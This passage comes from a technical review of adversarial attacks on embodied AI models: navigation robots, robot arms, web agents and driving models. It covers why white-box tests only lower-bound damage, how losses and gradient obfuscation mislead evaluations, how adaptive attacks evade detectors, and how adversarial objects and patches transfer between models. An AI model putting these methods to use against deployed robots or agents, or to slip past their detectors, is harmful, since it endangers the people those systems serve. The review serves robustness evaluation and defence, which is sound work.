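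Several of the 13 targets are related, so they are not 13 independent tests. Three are Qwen3-VL models that use the same type of encoder, SigLIP2, and a fourth, Cosmos-Reason2, is a further-trained version of one of them. Three more come from a single family with another encoder. Lou and colleagues list no encoder for five of the targets, so it is unclear from the results whether those models share one with the surrogates. None of the other eight targets uses CLIP, the surrogates' encoder, so the attack had to transfer to a different encoder on those models.

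RedPhys also includes agents that combine one of the target models with tools for zooming in on and rotating the picture. Depending on the model, adding the tools lowered the average success of the picture attacks by up to 5.7 points or raised it by up to 5.0. Changing the kind of agent can therefore affect how well an attack works even when the encoder and weights stay the same.

The RedPhys test uses single pictures and no robot moves, so a wrong answer does not necessarily mean a failed route. PhysPatch, the method most like a planted object, made almost no difference to the error rate. That may be because local changes transfer badly, but PhysPatch was also under the 16-step limit, compared with about 76 steps for the furniture in the study by Yang and colleagues. Lou and colleagues give no white-box result for PhysPatch, so it could equally have failed because the patch was too faint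 to mislead any model.

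## Whether white-box attacks find the greatest possible damage

A white-box test would put a ceiling on the damage from every attacker with the same budget, provided its search found the most damaging object the budget allows. A real search ends with some object $\hat o$, the best one it happened to reach, and the tester knows only that

$$D(\hat o, m) \;\le\; \max_{o \in O} D(o, m).$$

The damage measured in a white-box test is a lower bound on the maximum. If a repainted sofa lowers a robot's success rate from 80% to 50%, the test has shown that the robot is vulnerable, and the worst possible sofa would lower the rate by at least 30 points and perhaps all 80. A drop to only 78% would not show that the robot is safe, because a better search might find a far worse sofa. For the same reason, a robot that loses 10 points in a white-box test isn't necessarily more robust than one that loses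 30.

Carlini and colleagues explain why the greatest possible damage is hard to find. A tester can estimate average performance by averaging a few hundred random trials, but the worst case may depend on a single object among an astronomical number, and computing it exactly is usually intractable.

### Searches that stop in the wrong place

A gradient search changes the texture in small steps that each improve the loss, and stops when no small step helps. It can therefore settle on a texture that does more damage than similar textures but less than a very different one would. Restarting from other random textures may find a more damaging one. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, note that repeating an attack on an image classifier often lowers the classifier's accuracy by a further 10% or more. A search can also end while small steps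 would still increase the damage, as the furniture attacks on HAMT did at 300 batches.

The weakness a test measures can depend as much on the tester's search method as on the number of steps. In black-box attacks on HAMT, Li and Jiang tuned the same kind of smooth noise with three standard query methods, which gave attack success rates of 39.33%, 20.22% and 19.10%. Their own search reached 47.87%.

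### A loss that counts every image equally

Even a perfect search can miss the most damaging attack if the loss doesn't match the damage. Ying, Qiaoben and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent Attack*, studied this problem in robots that travel to a given point in the Habitat simulator. The attacker knows the model and adds one fixed noise pattern to every frame from the robot's sensor. In the established method, which comes from image classification, the attacker collects frames from the robot's normal runs and looks for noise that makes the robot's preferred action less probable on average across those frames.

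That average treats all mistakes as equally serious. Ying and colleagues start instead from the total reward $J$ that the robot can expect over an episode, and show that its gradient with respect to the noise $\delta$ is

$$\nabla_\delta J = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s,a}\Big[\,Q_\delta(s,a)\;\nabla_\delta \ln \pi(a \mid s+\delta)\Big].$$

Here $s$ is what the robot observes and $a$ is the action it takes, both sampled from runs with the noise switched on. $\pi(a \mid s+\delta)$ is the probability of that action, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. $Q_\delta(s,a)$ is the reward the robot collects on average after taking action $a$ with the noise still on. The formula weights each change in an action's probability by how much that action is worth in the long run. The attacker follows the gradient downhill, which makes the most valuable actions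 less likely.

Suppose that in a corridor, veering left leads to a future reward of 9.0 and veering right to 8.9, while at a junction, the correct turn leads to 9.0 and the wrong one to 0. Noise that shifts a probability of 0.5 from the better action to the worse one reduces the robot's expected reward by 0.05 in the corridor and 4.5 at the junction. The averaged loss counts both changes equally. Since most frames show corridors, a search that uses this loss will use most of its budget on mistakes that barely reduce the reward.

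The established method's second fault is that its frames come from the undisturbed robot, but a robot under attack wanders into places that those frames don't show. Ying and colleagues therefore collect new runs as they develop the noise. They propose two ways of estimating $Q_\delta$, both named after the universal adversarial perturbation (UAP), a single pattern for all images. Reward UAP adds up the rewards the robot collected in the rest of the run, or uses the model's estimate of them. Trajectory UAP requires only a record of whether the robot arrived. It gives no weight to failed runs and, in successful ones, more weight to actions near the end.

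The table gives success rates on three sets of indoor scenes, for one model that uses colour images and another that uses only depth. Each method built its noise from five runs.

| Sensor and scenes | No attack | Averaging over frames | Reward UAP | Trajectory UAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, Habitat-test | 52% | 13% | 16% | 5% |
| Colour, Gibson | 83% | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| Colour, Matterport3D | 51% | 0% | 1% | 2% |
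| Depth, Habitat-test | 93% | 48% | 49% | 49% |
| Depth, Gibson | 92% | 44% | 9% | 5% |
| Depth, Matterport3D | 80% | 4% | 2% | 1% |

The new losses made a large difference only for the depth model on Gibson. On Matterport3D, averaging left the colour model with no successes, so no other method could have done better. The formula shows that averaging isn't optimal in general, but an attacker who uses it may still do the greatest possible damage.

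The tie for the depth model on Habitat-test is misleading, though. When Ying and colleagues allowed more runs for building the noise, the success rates changed as follows:

| Runs used | Averaging over frames | Reward UAP | Trajectory UAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48% | 49% | 49% |
| 10 | 51% | 43% | 45% |
| 15 | 49% | 16% | 47% |

The model, the budget and the attacker's knowledge stayed the same throughout. With five runs, about half the episodes survived under each of the three methods, and a tester might reasonably have concluded that the search had found the maximum damage. With 15 runs, only 16% survived Reward UAP. More data did not improve the averaging method, which suggests that its loss was the problem. Estimates of long-run reward from a few episodes are noisy, so a different set of 15 runs might give a rather different figure, and nothing in the results suggests that survival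 would stop falling at 15 runs.

The furniture attacks on HAMT show the effect of the loss even more clearly. The robot still completed 53.85% of its R2R instructions when the objects were meant to steer it. Objects meant only to stop it ended 75.98% of episodes at once, nearly all of them failures, so it can't have completed many more than 24% of its instructions. The two sets of episodes differ slightly, but a repainted sofa can clearly do more damage than the fall of about 29 points under the steering attack.

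### Undetected objects and failed journeys

In attacks on modular robots, the loss often covers only the detector. In *Towards Physically-Realizable Adversarial Attacks in Embodied Vision Navigation*, Chen, Tu and colleagues (2024) attached a partly transparent patch to a television that the robot had to find. They rendered the television from camera positions in circles around it and used gradients to adjust the patch's colours, then its opacity, so that the robot's detector would miss the television. Their loss did not include the robot's route.

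The patch raised the share of views in which the detector missed the television from 19.01% to 98.35%. The robot still found the television in 60% of episodes, compared with 100% without the patch.

A detection failure rate of 85% may be nearly harmless to navigation while one of 98% is not, partly because a moving robot gets many looks at its target and may need only one detection. Suppose it gets 20 looks and each is an independent chance. A detector that misses the television in 98.35% of views would miss it all 20 times in about 72% of episodes. An older attack, which repaints the whole object, made the detector miss the television in 85.12% of views. At that rate, the detector would miss it all 20 times in only about 4% of episodes, and in Chen, Tu and colleagues' test the repainted television did not lower the success rate at all. The calculation is only a rough guide, because neighbouring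 views are similar and so real looks aren't independent.

Switching software may also have weakened the patch. Chen, Tu and colleagues built it in the Mitsuba 3 renderer but ran the navigation test in Habitat, whose renderer doesn't support transparent materials.

The success rate also does not reflect some of the harm. In the first preprint, SPL fell from 63.03% to 14.81%. Averaged over only the 60% of episodes that succeeded, SPL was about 25%, compared with 63% before, so the robot often took a long detour before it found the television.

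That preprint covered only the television and reported a drop in success of about 40%. A later version added other targets, and the average success rate fell by much less, from 94.85% to 72.46%. The success rate for the bed did not change, though its SPL fell. For the plant, the older full-texture attack did more harm than the patch. This shows that altering a plant can do more damage than the patch result suggests, but not that the search for a patch failed, because the full-texture attack can alter the whole object.

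The samples are small. One success rate in the later version is 93.75%, or 15 out of 16, which can't come from 100 episodes for that target. The rates fit roughly 12 to 25 episodes per target, so there may have been 100 across all targets. If the television had 20 episodes, its 60% rate has a margin of error of about 21 points. The unchanged rate for the bed is also weak evidence, since a patch that made the robot fail one episode in ten would still leave all 16 successful episodes unchanged about 18% of the time.

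The detection figures have a similar problem, because some or all of the test views may not have been new to the attacker. The later version describes 100 unseen views, but its detection figure of 98.35% corresponds to 119 out of 121. The first preprint gives the same percentage for a test with 121 views, and it also lists 121 views for optimising the patch.

### Too few views, and a sign of an incomplete search

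Chen, Tu and colleagues also varied how many views they used to optimise the patch. A patch optimised from a single view made the detector miss the television in about 74% of views, while one optimised from many views did so in 89.26%. Both attacks had full access to the detector, but a tester who used only one view would have underestimated the weakness by about 15 percentage points. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern with HAMT when they rendered one standing point instead of three.

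Their opacity tests give more direct evidence that the search missed the maximum. An optimised texture made the detector fail in 90.91% of views at 60% opacity, but in only 87.60% at 80%. An attacker can make a more opaque patch look exactly like a less opaque one by painting some of the television's own surface into the texture, so the most damaging patch at 80% must be at least as damaging as the most damaging one at 60%. The difference is only four views, and the limit on how far the texture could move from its random start may have contributed. Still, because the attacker has a wider choice of patches at 80%, the search is a more likely explanation for the weaker attack than the model.

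### Parts of the robot without gradients

A loss based on the whole journey would suit these attacks better, but the gradient usually can't be computed past the detector. Chen, Tu and colleagues' robot accepts a detection when the detector's confidence reaches 0.5, so a patch that lowers the confidence from 0.90 to 0.55 does not change the route, and a loss based on the journey gives a gradient search no direction to follow.

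Attackers can sometimes get round a non-differentiable step, such as a search over a map, by running it normally in the forward pass and replacing it with a smooth approximation when they compute gradients. Tramèr and colleagues warn that this works only if the step is almost smooth already, which is rarely true of a map search. Testers can instead attack the detector alone, but they then learn only the greatest damage to detection and have to measure its effect on the robot's journey separately.

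Islam and colleagues planned 20 diversions for the outdoor robot LM-Nav, ten in each of two areas. They altered stored photographs along each diversion so that CLIP would match them to the landmarks in the user's command. All 20 diversions took the robot to a different end point from the one the user intended, but it reached the attacker's chosen place in 90% of cases in the larger area and only 30% in the smaller one.

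The cause was LM-Nav's route search, which adds up the scores for all the landmarks. An altered photograph early in the route could have such a high total that it drew the robot back and kept it from reaching the final place. Islam and colleagues had optimised each photograph to fit its own landmark, without a term for the sum that decides the route. The 30% is therefore weak evidence of how well LM-Nav resists diversion. An attacker who accounted for the sum might well do better.

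### Defences that hide gradients

A defence can also make gradients useless without making the model harder to mislead. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences for image classifiers and found that seven relied on this effect. Some contained steps without usable gradients. Some were random, so each gradient came from a slightly different model. Others made the gradients vanish or explode as they passed back through many layers.

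k-Winners-Take-All, one of the defences that Tramèr and colleagues studied, is designed to do this. In each layer of the network, it keeps only the largest values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change in the picture changes which values are kept, and the output jumps. The gradient describes only the small flat area between two jumps, so following it doesn't help the attacker.

The defence's inventors reported that a classifier with additional protective training kept 50.0% accuracy under attack. Tramèr and colleagues averaged over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the picture to estimate the slope over a wider area. After 100 steps, their attack had found pictures within the same budget that the earlier attacks had missed, and accuracy fell to 0.16%.

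A white-box attacker, who knows the model's weights, can do everything a black-box attacker can, but a particular gradient method may cause less damage than a particular query method. A study that runs only the gradient method can therefore report less damage than a patient black-box attacker could cause, in which case its result isn't an upper bound even on black-box damage.

### When the attacker knows about the detector

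Some defences try to detect and reject adversarial pictures. Islam and colleagues' detector for LM-Nav adds very faint random noise to a stored photograph and measures how far CLIP's representation of it moves. Using a threshold on that distance, the detector correctly classified 96.3% of a balanced sample in a graph of 278 places.

But the attacker in this test did not know about the detector. The search made the photographs match a landmark and did not penalize sensitivity to noise, so that sensitivity may be only a by-product of the search. Islam and colleagues did not test an attack that also aimed for stability under noise, so the 96.3% applies to attackers who do not try to evade the detector.

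Carlini and colleagues see no justification for evaluating a defence against an attacker who doesn't know it exists. Kerckhoffs' principle allows the defence a small secret, but it must be one that an attacker can't extract through queries. Fresh random noise qualifies. The threshold and the strength of the noise are part of the design, so a tester should assume that the attacker knows them.

Tramèr and colleagues defeated two similar detectors for image classifiers by adapting their attacks. The first detector relied on the same assumption, that adversarial pictures are less stable under noise, and its inventors reported a detection rate of 71.4%. They had also tested an attack that allowed for the noise, but the classifier labelled the resulting pictures with abnormally high confidence, which the detector also picked up.

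Tramèr and colleagues instead altered each picture so that its class scores resembled those of an ordinary picture from another class. Detection fell to 17%. When they also averaged over the noise during the search, the detector caught none of the altered pictures, and the classifier mislabelled all of them. The second detector combined a noise check with a test of how easily a further attack could change the label. Its detection rate fell to 0%, as did the classifier's accuracy on one set of pictures.

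These results don't prove that Islam and colleagues' detector would also fail. Their original attack imitates the representation of something else, much as Tramèr and colleagues' first step did, and the detector caught it. To evade the detector, an attacker would need at least the second step, stability under noise, which might be harder to achieve with CLIP. Nobody has tried this, so the detector's value against a well-informed attacker is unknown.

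Some defences hold up better than others. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tests defences against printed patches, which are closer to a planted object than altered files are. Attacks designed with full knowledge of the defence easily bypassed SAC, but PAD remained robust. According to the paper, this is because the stronger defences look for properties that all effective patches share, so an attacker who removes those properties also weakens the patch.

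An attacker can also know how a defence works without knowing the model it protects. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), the adaptive attacker knows the defence's inputs, prompts and decision rules but not the model's weights or gradients, and can query the defended agent for up to ten rounds. Someone who had read a manufacturer's security documentation would be in much the same position.

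### Narrowing the gap

Some checks can reveal that a search has missed the greatest possible damage, though none can prove that it has found it. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps to see whether the attack improves, raising the perturbation budget to confirm that the damage grows, and allowing very large changes to confirm that the model then fails almost completely. The furniture attacks fail the first check at their standard 300 batches, because more steps still improve them.

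More restarts and steps help only if the loss is right, so the tester should also try several losses. On one classifier with built-in detectors, the original attack tried to raise the highest score among all the detectors for wrong labels. It could do this by raising every detector's score equally, without changing the classifier's answer. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted the detector for one wrong label at a time and kept the best result. In one version of the defence, this lowered accuracy under attack from 30% to 11%. Doubling the steps and adding ten restarts then lowered it by only one more point, and a search can't give much stronger evidence that it has found the greatest damage. The equivalent for a navigator would be to target STOP and each wrong neighbouring point in turn, and also to try a loss based on long-run reward.

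When several attacks are tested, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends keeping the most damaging one for each image. This is fair if the attacker can alter every image differently, but it overstates the damage from an object planted in the scene, such as a sofa, because the attacker can't swap it between episodes. For a fixed object, the tester has to choose one version using practice episodes and report its result on new ones.

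A black-box attack that queries the system is a useful check on a white-box attack that uses its gradients. The tester should apply both to the same set of objects and compare the results episode by episode. If the query attack often succeeds where the gradient attack failed, something is probably hiding the gradients or the gradient search was poor. If the results agree, that is weaker evidence that the gradient attack worked properly, since random defences can also defeat many query attacks. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that the usual signs of hidden gradients don't catch every case, particularly in defences that inject random noise into the network.

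Adapting an attack to a defence also takes skilled work. Tramèr and colleagues used improved attacks to break all 13 defences they examined, even though nearly all of the defences' inventors had tried adaptive attacks of their own. The team concluded that nobody could automate the process. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) have since built a language-model agent that broke 75% of defences written as exercises but only 13% of those from real research code. Another model broke 21% of the real ones. Language models have improved a great deal since those March 2025 results, so testers may now be able to automate much more of this work.

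Only a proof can bound the damage from above. If someone proves that no allowed object costs the robot more than $U$ points, then

$$D(\hat o, m) \;\le\; \max_{o \in O} D(o, m) \;\le\; U,$$

and the distance between the two ends shows how much remains unknown. Carlini and colleagues prefer such proofs where they exist. In 2019, though, the methods mostly needed networks designed for the purpose, covered only small changes, and were often too slow for even modest networks. A proof also applies only to the particular inputs it covers and gives no guarantee for others.

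For a robot that moves between fixed points and always takes its most probable option, a proof could go one move at a time. If no allowed texture changes the first move, the robot always reaches the same second point, and the proof can continue from there. Each step would have to cover all the earlier views in the robot's memory, because the same sofa appears in several of them. If even one move could change, the proof would need to follow every route that branches off from it. The proof would also have to be redone for each instruction. The furniture attacks have a budget of about 76 colour steps, which is far larger than the changes that certificates could handle in 2019.

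## How much damage carries over to unseen models

Few researchers have built an object to attack one navigator and tested it on another, and the two main studies got different results. About nine-tenths of the damage carried over in a 2020 study, but the damage fell sharply in a 2025 study when the target used a different vision-language model. Experiments on robot arms help explain the difference.

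Li and Jiang attacked both HAMT and MapGPT, but they searched for new noise on each model, so their results don't show transfer. They present the attacks as evidence of generality, and their search does work on both kinds of navigator, but noise made for one might do nothing to the other. The text that PINA developed on NavGPT with GPT-3.5 did transfer to GPT-4, but that attack works through language, so we learn little from it about how either model would interpret images of objects such as a sofa.

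### Repainted rooms in 2020

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Spatiotemporal Attacks for Embodied Agents*, attacked robots that move through a simulated house to answer a question, such as which room the chessboard is in. They describe their work as the first study of adversarial attacks on agents of this kind. They built the attack on an agent called PACMAN, which first navigates to the object and then answers from what it has seen. The attack goes as follows:

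1. The attacker runs PACMAN and uses gradients to find the three recent views that most influenced its output.
2. A differentiable renderer redraws the objects in those views, such as a sofa and a laptop.
3. The attacker adjusts the objects' textures to make the correct answer less probable. For attacks on navigation, the textures push the robot to output STOP.
4. The attacker averages the result over five viewing angles, so that the textures still work as the robot moves.

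The attacker could change each pixel in the rendered picture by at most 32 steps out of 255. That is less than half the limit Yang and colleagues used, but this attacker repaints several objects at once.

Liu, Huang and colleagues then tested the attack on three other agents. NAV-GRU has a different kind of memory for navigation, NAV-React has no memory, and VIS-VGG has a different visual encoder. The table gives the results for tasks that start 50 steps from the target.

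| Agent | Final distance from target, clean → attacked | Increase | Correct answers, clean → attacked | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACMAN (white-box) | 3.82 → 5.58 m | 1.76 m | 39.94% → 3.42% | 36.52 |
| NAV-GRU | 3.92 → 5.42 m | 1.50 m | 38.26% → 5.15% | 33.11 |
| NAV-React | 4.17 → 5.70 m | 1.53 m | 37.62% → 5.39% | 32.23 |
| VIS-VGG | 3.67 → 5.62 m | 1.95 m | 37.84% → 4.29% | 33.55 |

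Between 88% and 92% of the damage carried over when measured by correct answers, and between 85% and 111% when measured by distance. The top figure is above 100% because the attack did more damage to VIS-VGG than to the model it was built on.

The distances are weak evidence that the attack transfers well, because the robots started 5.68 metres from the target and all four stayed close to where they began. An attack that makes a robot stop can't do much more damage than that, so a weaker attack might have produced nearly the same figures. The 30-step tasks leave more room for differences. In those, the attack left PACMAN 0.76 metres farther from the target than without an attack, compared with 0.49 metres for NAV-GRU, 0.45 for VIS-VGG and 0.10 for NAV-React. About 60% of the damage therefore carried over to two of the agents and 13% to the third, although NAV-React had little progress to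 lose, since it got only 0.13 metres closer to the target without an attack. In the 10-step tasks, the attack moved PACMAN's stopping point by only one centimetre, so there was almost no damage to carry over.

It is also unclear how much the target models differ from PACMAN. NAV-GRU and NAV-React navigate differently, but if they use the same visual encoder and answering module, an attack on PACMAN's answers is close to a white-box attack on theirs. VIS-VGG is better evidence of transfer to unseen models because its visual encoder is different.

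Two older attacks that Liu, Huang and colleagues ran for comparison also transferred well. Both were designed for still scenes and were much weaker on PACMAN, but 84% to 98% of their effect on the 50-step answers carried over. High transfer therefore seems to come from the similarity of these four agents, or from their general fragility, more than from anything special about the new attack.

There is some direct evidence that PACMAN is fragile. In a separate test on 110 questions, it answered 22.14% correctly when the objects carried random noise and 5.67% when they carried adversarial textures. It usually scores about 50% on tasks of that length, so noise alone probably accounted for more than half of the loss. The noise was much stronger than the attack's budget allowed, so the test isn't a fair comparison of random and adversarial textures. Still, an agent that loses this much accuracy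 to noise is likely to do worse with many odd textures, whichever model was used to make them. Liu, Huang and colleagues did not repeat the test on the other three agents.

Changing the question weakened the attack more than changing the model. When PACMAN answered a different question about the same repainted object, its accuracy under attack on 50-step tasks rose from 3.52% to 7.98%. Replacing PACMAN with another agent raised accuracy by two points at most. The first comparison used only 99 questions, so the 4.5-point rise amounts to about four more correct answers. Still, the difference suggests that the three "unseen" models were fairly similar to PACMAN.

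The textures were also less effective when the simulator's own renderer drew the scene instead of the differentiable one. Liu, Huang and colleagues suggest that saving the textures as compressed image files lost some detail and that the two renderers draw the same scene slightly differently.

### AdvOF and four newer navigators

In *Disrupting Vision-Language Model-Driven Navigation Services via Adversarial Object Fusion*, Xie, He and colleagues (2025) present AdvOF, an attack on four agents with a more recent design: VLMaps, CoW, CLIP-Fields and ORION. They describe each agent as using a vision-language model to build a map that stores visual features for every spot. To find a chair, the agent compares the features at each spot with the features of the word "chair" and goes to the best match.

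AdvOF alters an object so that the map gives it the wrong label. The attacker represents the object as a cloud of coloured points and makes small changes to them, again up to 32 steps out of 255, while keeping the object's colours and shape close to the original. The loss draws the object's features towards those of a picture of another object and of the word for it. Another term keeps the background's features as they were, so that the attack affects only the chosen object. Views in which the object is large and easy to recognise count for more.

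In one example, the agent's perception labelled a chair as "chair" with a confidence of 0.44 before the attack and as "table" with a confidence of 0.81 after it.

For each agent and dataset, Xie and colleagues chose 20 scenes, 10 objects per scene and 10 instructions per object, or 2,000 instructions in total. These involve only 200 objects, so they are not 2,000 independent tests. To apply the attack, the researchers replaced the object's part of the colour and depth images and then rebuilt the map. An episode succeeded if the robot stopped within one metre of its target.

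They then changed three things, one at a time:

| What changed | Result |
|---|---|
| The visual encoder inside the same type of vision-language model | The attack's performance declined by at most 25.0% |
| The dataset of scenes, with the same kinds of object | It declined by at most 7.9% |
| The agent, and with it the vision-language model | It fell much further, to about the level of older attacks with white-box access |

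The encoder test covered two vision-language models, CLIP (in a smaller and a larger version) and LSeg. LSeg labels each pixel of an image by comparing it with words, and its encoder can be either a transformer (ViT-L/16) or a convolutional network (ResNet101). A 25% decline would mean, for instance, that an attack that misled the source 80% of the time misled the target 60% of the time.

AdvOF carried over from one version of LSeg to the other better than research on image classifiers would suggest. Wang, Ge and colleagues found that an attack built on one convolutional network had little effect on a transformer. But both versions of LSeg match pixels to words, and AdvOF targets that matching directly, which may be why the difference in architecture mattered so little.

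The test on scene datasets doesn't involve an unseen model. Xie and colleagues say that, for the same object, another dataset amounts to another set of views. The 7.9% shows that AdvOF works from new viewpoints, as they designed it to.

The third test comes closest to attacking a robot without knowing which model it uses. Xie and colleagues point out that the transferred attack was about as strong as the best older attack was with full access. The older attacks weren't very good, though, so the comparison gives an attacker little reason for confidence. Two of them alter flat images, and Xie and colleagues found that these had a limited effect on navigation because the robot sees the object from many sides. A third, the 2020 attack by Liu, Huang and colleagues, worked on routes similar to those the attacker had prepared for but did poorly when an instruction led the robot a different way.

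All four comparison attacks are optimised, so the test doesn't show how a random texture would have affected the target. This matters more for the transferred attack than for the white-box one, because the transferred attack has a smaller effect and the object's odd appearance might account for a larger share of it.

The 2020 and 2025 results are compatible if they differ mainly because of how closely the source and target models were related. PACMAN and its three variants share most of their design, whereas VLMaps and the other three agents do not use the same vision-language model. The two studies also differ in the robot's task, the number of objects the attacker changed and the measure of damage, so they can't show on their own whether relatedness explains the different results.

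### Supporting evidence from robot arms

Researchers have tested transfer in more detail on robot arms, which use cameras and many of the same visual encoders as navigation systems. Robot arms are different machines with different tasks, so these results are only supporting evidence for navigation.

Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Patch*, trained a simulated gripper with a camera on its wrist to reach for a soup can. They then optimised the texture of a mustard bottle so that the gripper would go to the bottle instead. They had the weights of a policy that uses ResNet18, a small convolutional network, as its visual encoder. They tested the same bottle on policies with three other encoders:

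| Visual encoder | Failed to reach the can | Went to the bottle |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 (white-box) | 81.12% | 79.08% |
| ResNet34 | 78.32% | 71.20% |
| VGG16 | 70.08% | 59.68% |
| Inception-v3 | 70.28% | 56.68% |

The attack kept nearly all of its effect on ResNet34, a deeper version of ResNet18. On the other two models, the failure rate was about 86% of the white-box rate, and the share of grippers that went to the bottle was between 72% and 75%.

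These failure rates include any failures that would have happened without the attack. Lee and colleagues started from positions where their baseline policy could succeed, but a policy with another encoder might fail from some of those positions anyway. The last column is easier to trust. When Lee and colleagues optimised the bottle only to disrupt the gripper, not to attract it, the gripper went to the bottle in 0.04% of episodes, so a policy with a different encoder is unlikely to go there more than half the time by accident.

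That is surprising, because targeted attacks usually transfer badly between image classifiers. But all four policies learned to reach for objects, apparently in the same simulator and by the same method, so they probably learned similar links between an object's appearance and where to move, even though their encoders differ.

Lu and colleagues tested a printed-style patch on larger models. Their surrogate was OpenVLA-7B, and their main target was OpenVLA-oft-w, a later model that other researchers built from OpenVLA with a different training recipe. The patch cut the target's success rate on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, from 98.25% to 5.75%. Six older types of patch cut it to between 41.25% and 69.25%.

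The surrogate in that test was trained on LIBERO-Long, one part of LIBERO. When Lu and colleagues instead used an OpenVLA surrogate trained on BridgeData V2, a collection of recordings from real robots, the target still completed 40.25% of tasks. They call this the "physical" setting, which refers to the surrogate's data, but the attacked robot was simulated.

They also tested four versions of OpenVLA-oft, each trained on a different part of LIBERO. The table gives the success rates, with 100 attempts per cell, and shows how much the surrogate's training data can matter. UMA is one of the older types of patch, and the version used here attacks one direction of the arm's movement.

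| Patch | Surrogate trained on | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98% | 98% | 98% | 94% |
| UMA | LIBERO-Long | 79% | 95% | 69% | 3% |
| UMA | BridgeData V2 | 96% | 90% | 90% | 83% |
| Lu and colleagues' patch | LIBERO-Long | 66% | 43% | 62% | 3% |
| Lu and colleagues' patch | BridgeData V2 | 69% | 74% | 76% | 27% |

In the last column, patches from the older and newer methods each lowered the target's score by 91 points when the surrogate and the target had both trained on LIBERO-Long. When the surrogate had trained on BridgeData instead, the drop for the same target was only 11 points with the older method and 67 with the newer one.

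Lu and colleagues' patch probably transfers better to unseen models because it attacks the surrogate's internal features rather than its final actions. When they removed the part of the loss that targets those features, the four target models' average task success rate in the BridgeData test rose from 61.50% to 85.75%. They also found that the patch did more damage than older patches to π0, which they consider a harder test because it has a different backbone and different training data.

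Before a model can move an arm towards a cup, it has to find the arm in the picture. *VLA-Hijack* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) targets this step because all such models would need to do it. Its patch weakens the features of the real arm and looks like an arm to the model, which then plans its movements from the wrong place.

The patch produced an average failure rate of 63.68% across 12 target models, compared with about 18% to 21% for the best earlier attacks. The 12 models come from only three architectures (OpenVLA, UniVLA and CronusVLA), so they are closer to three separate tests than twelve. The failure rate also includes tasks that a model would have failed without an attack, but those failures can't explain the 43-point lead over the strongest earlier attack.

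An ordinary picture of a robot arm, used as a control with no optimisation, did better than several of the sophisticated attacks. This result is more revealing than the average because when a patch fails to beat a photograph on an unseen model, the optimisation has mostly fitted the patch to quirks of the surrogate.

### Does a shared encoder or model family explain it?

The table collects the results. "Effect" means the fall in success unless the cell gives another measure, so the rows are not directly comparable. A dash marks a missing value.

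| Study | Source | Target | How closely related | White-box effect | Transferred effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, navigation | PACMAN | NAV-GRU | Variant with different memory | 36.5 points fewer correct answers | 33.1 points |
| Same | PACMAN | NAV-React | Variant without memory | 36.5 points | 32.2 points |
| Same | PACMAN | VIS-VGG | Variant with a different encoder | 36.5 points | 33.6 points |
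| Xie and colleagues, navigation | LSeg or CLIP with one encoder | The same with another encoder | Same type of vision-language model | – | At most 25.0% weaker |
| Same | One agent | Another agent | Different vision-language model | – | Much weaker, similar to older white-box attacks |
| Lee and colleagues, arm | ResNet18 policy | ResNet34 policy | Same encoder family, same task | 81.1% failed | 78.3% failed |
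| Same | ResNet18 policy | VGG16 policy | Different encoder, same task | 81.1% failed | 70.1% failed |
| Same | ResNet18 policy | Inception-v3 policy | Different encoder, same task | 81.1% failed | 70.3% failed |
| Lu and colleagues, arm | OpenVLA-7B, LIBERO-Long | OpenVLA-oft-w | Same family, overlapping training data | – | 92.5 points |
| Same | OpenVLA-7B, BridgeData V2 | OpenVLA-oft-w | Same family, less similar training data | – | 58.0 points |
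| Same | OpenVLA-7B, LIBERO-Long | Four OpenVLA-oft models | Same family, one with overlapping data | – | 53.5 points |
| Same | OpenVLA-7B, BridgeData V2 | Four OpenVLA-oft models | Same family, less similar training data | – | 35.5 points |
| Fu and colleagues, arm | One surrogate | 12 models | Three architectures | – | 63.7% failed on average |

Attacks work clearly better on models closely related to the source model. They transferred better to ResNet34 than to VGG16, and AdvOF transferred better across a change of encoder than across a change of agent. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026) found an even larger gap for agents that use web browsers. An altered image made related models, such as a newer version of the source model, choose what the attacker wanted 81.2% to 93.5% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 23.8% for models from other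 families.

Attacks can carry over without a shared encoder, however. The mustard bottle kept most of its effect on VGG16 and Inception-v3, as did the textures made for PACMAN on VIS-VGG. In each case, the source and target models share a task and, as far as one can tell, much of their training.

Belonging to the same model family doesn't ensure strong transfer either. OpenVLA-oft descends from OpenVLA, yet the six older kinds of patch lowered the LIBERO-Long target's score by 32 to 91 points when the OpenVLA surrogate had trained on LIBERO-Long, and by only 4 to 14 points when it had trained on BridgeData. This comparison assumes that the patches worked on their own surrogates. The BridgeData patches were also developed on pictures of real kitchens but had to work in simulated ones, so the weaker transfer may come partly from the pictures and partly from what the surrogate learned.

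So the table better fits a broader rule that an attack carries over when the two models respond to the same features in the same way. Sharing an encoder, ancestor, task or training set makes this more likely. Gupta and colleagues similarly argue that networks with similar data and purposes learn similar functions. The rule is hard to test further with these studies because models that share one of these things usually share others.

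Results from driving fit the rule that attacks transfer better between similar models, but models with different architectures can still have similar encoders. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a mean transfer rate of 0.815 for patches exchanged between three models, and at least 0.73 for the least similar pairs. Transfer was strongest between Dolphins and LeapVAD, which both use CLIP-based encoders. The third model, OmniDrive, uses EVA-CLIP and was slightly harder to fool with patches from the other two. But EVA-CLIP learns to match images with text much as CLIP does, so all three encoders are similar. The high transfer rate between these models is therefore weak evidence that patches would transfer to a model with an unrelated encoder.

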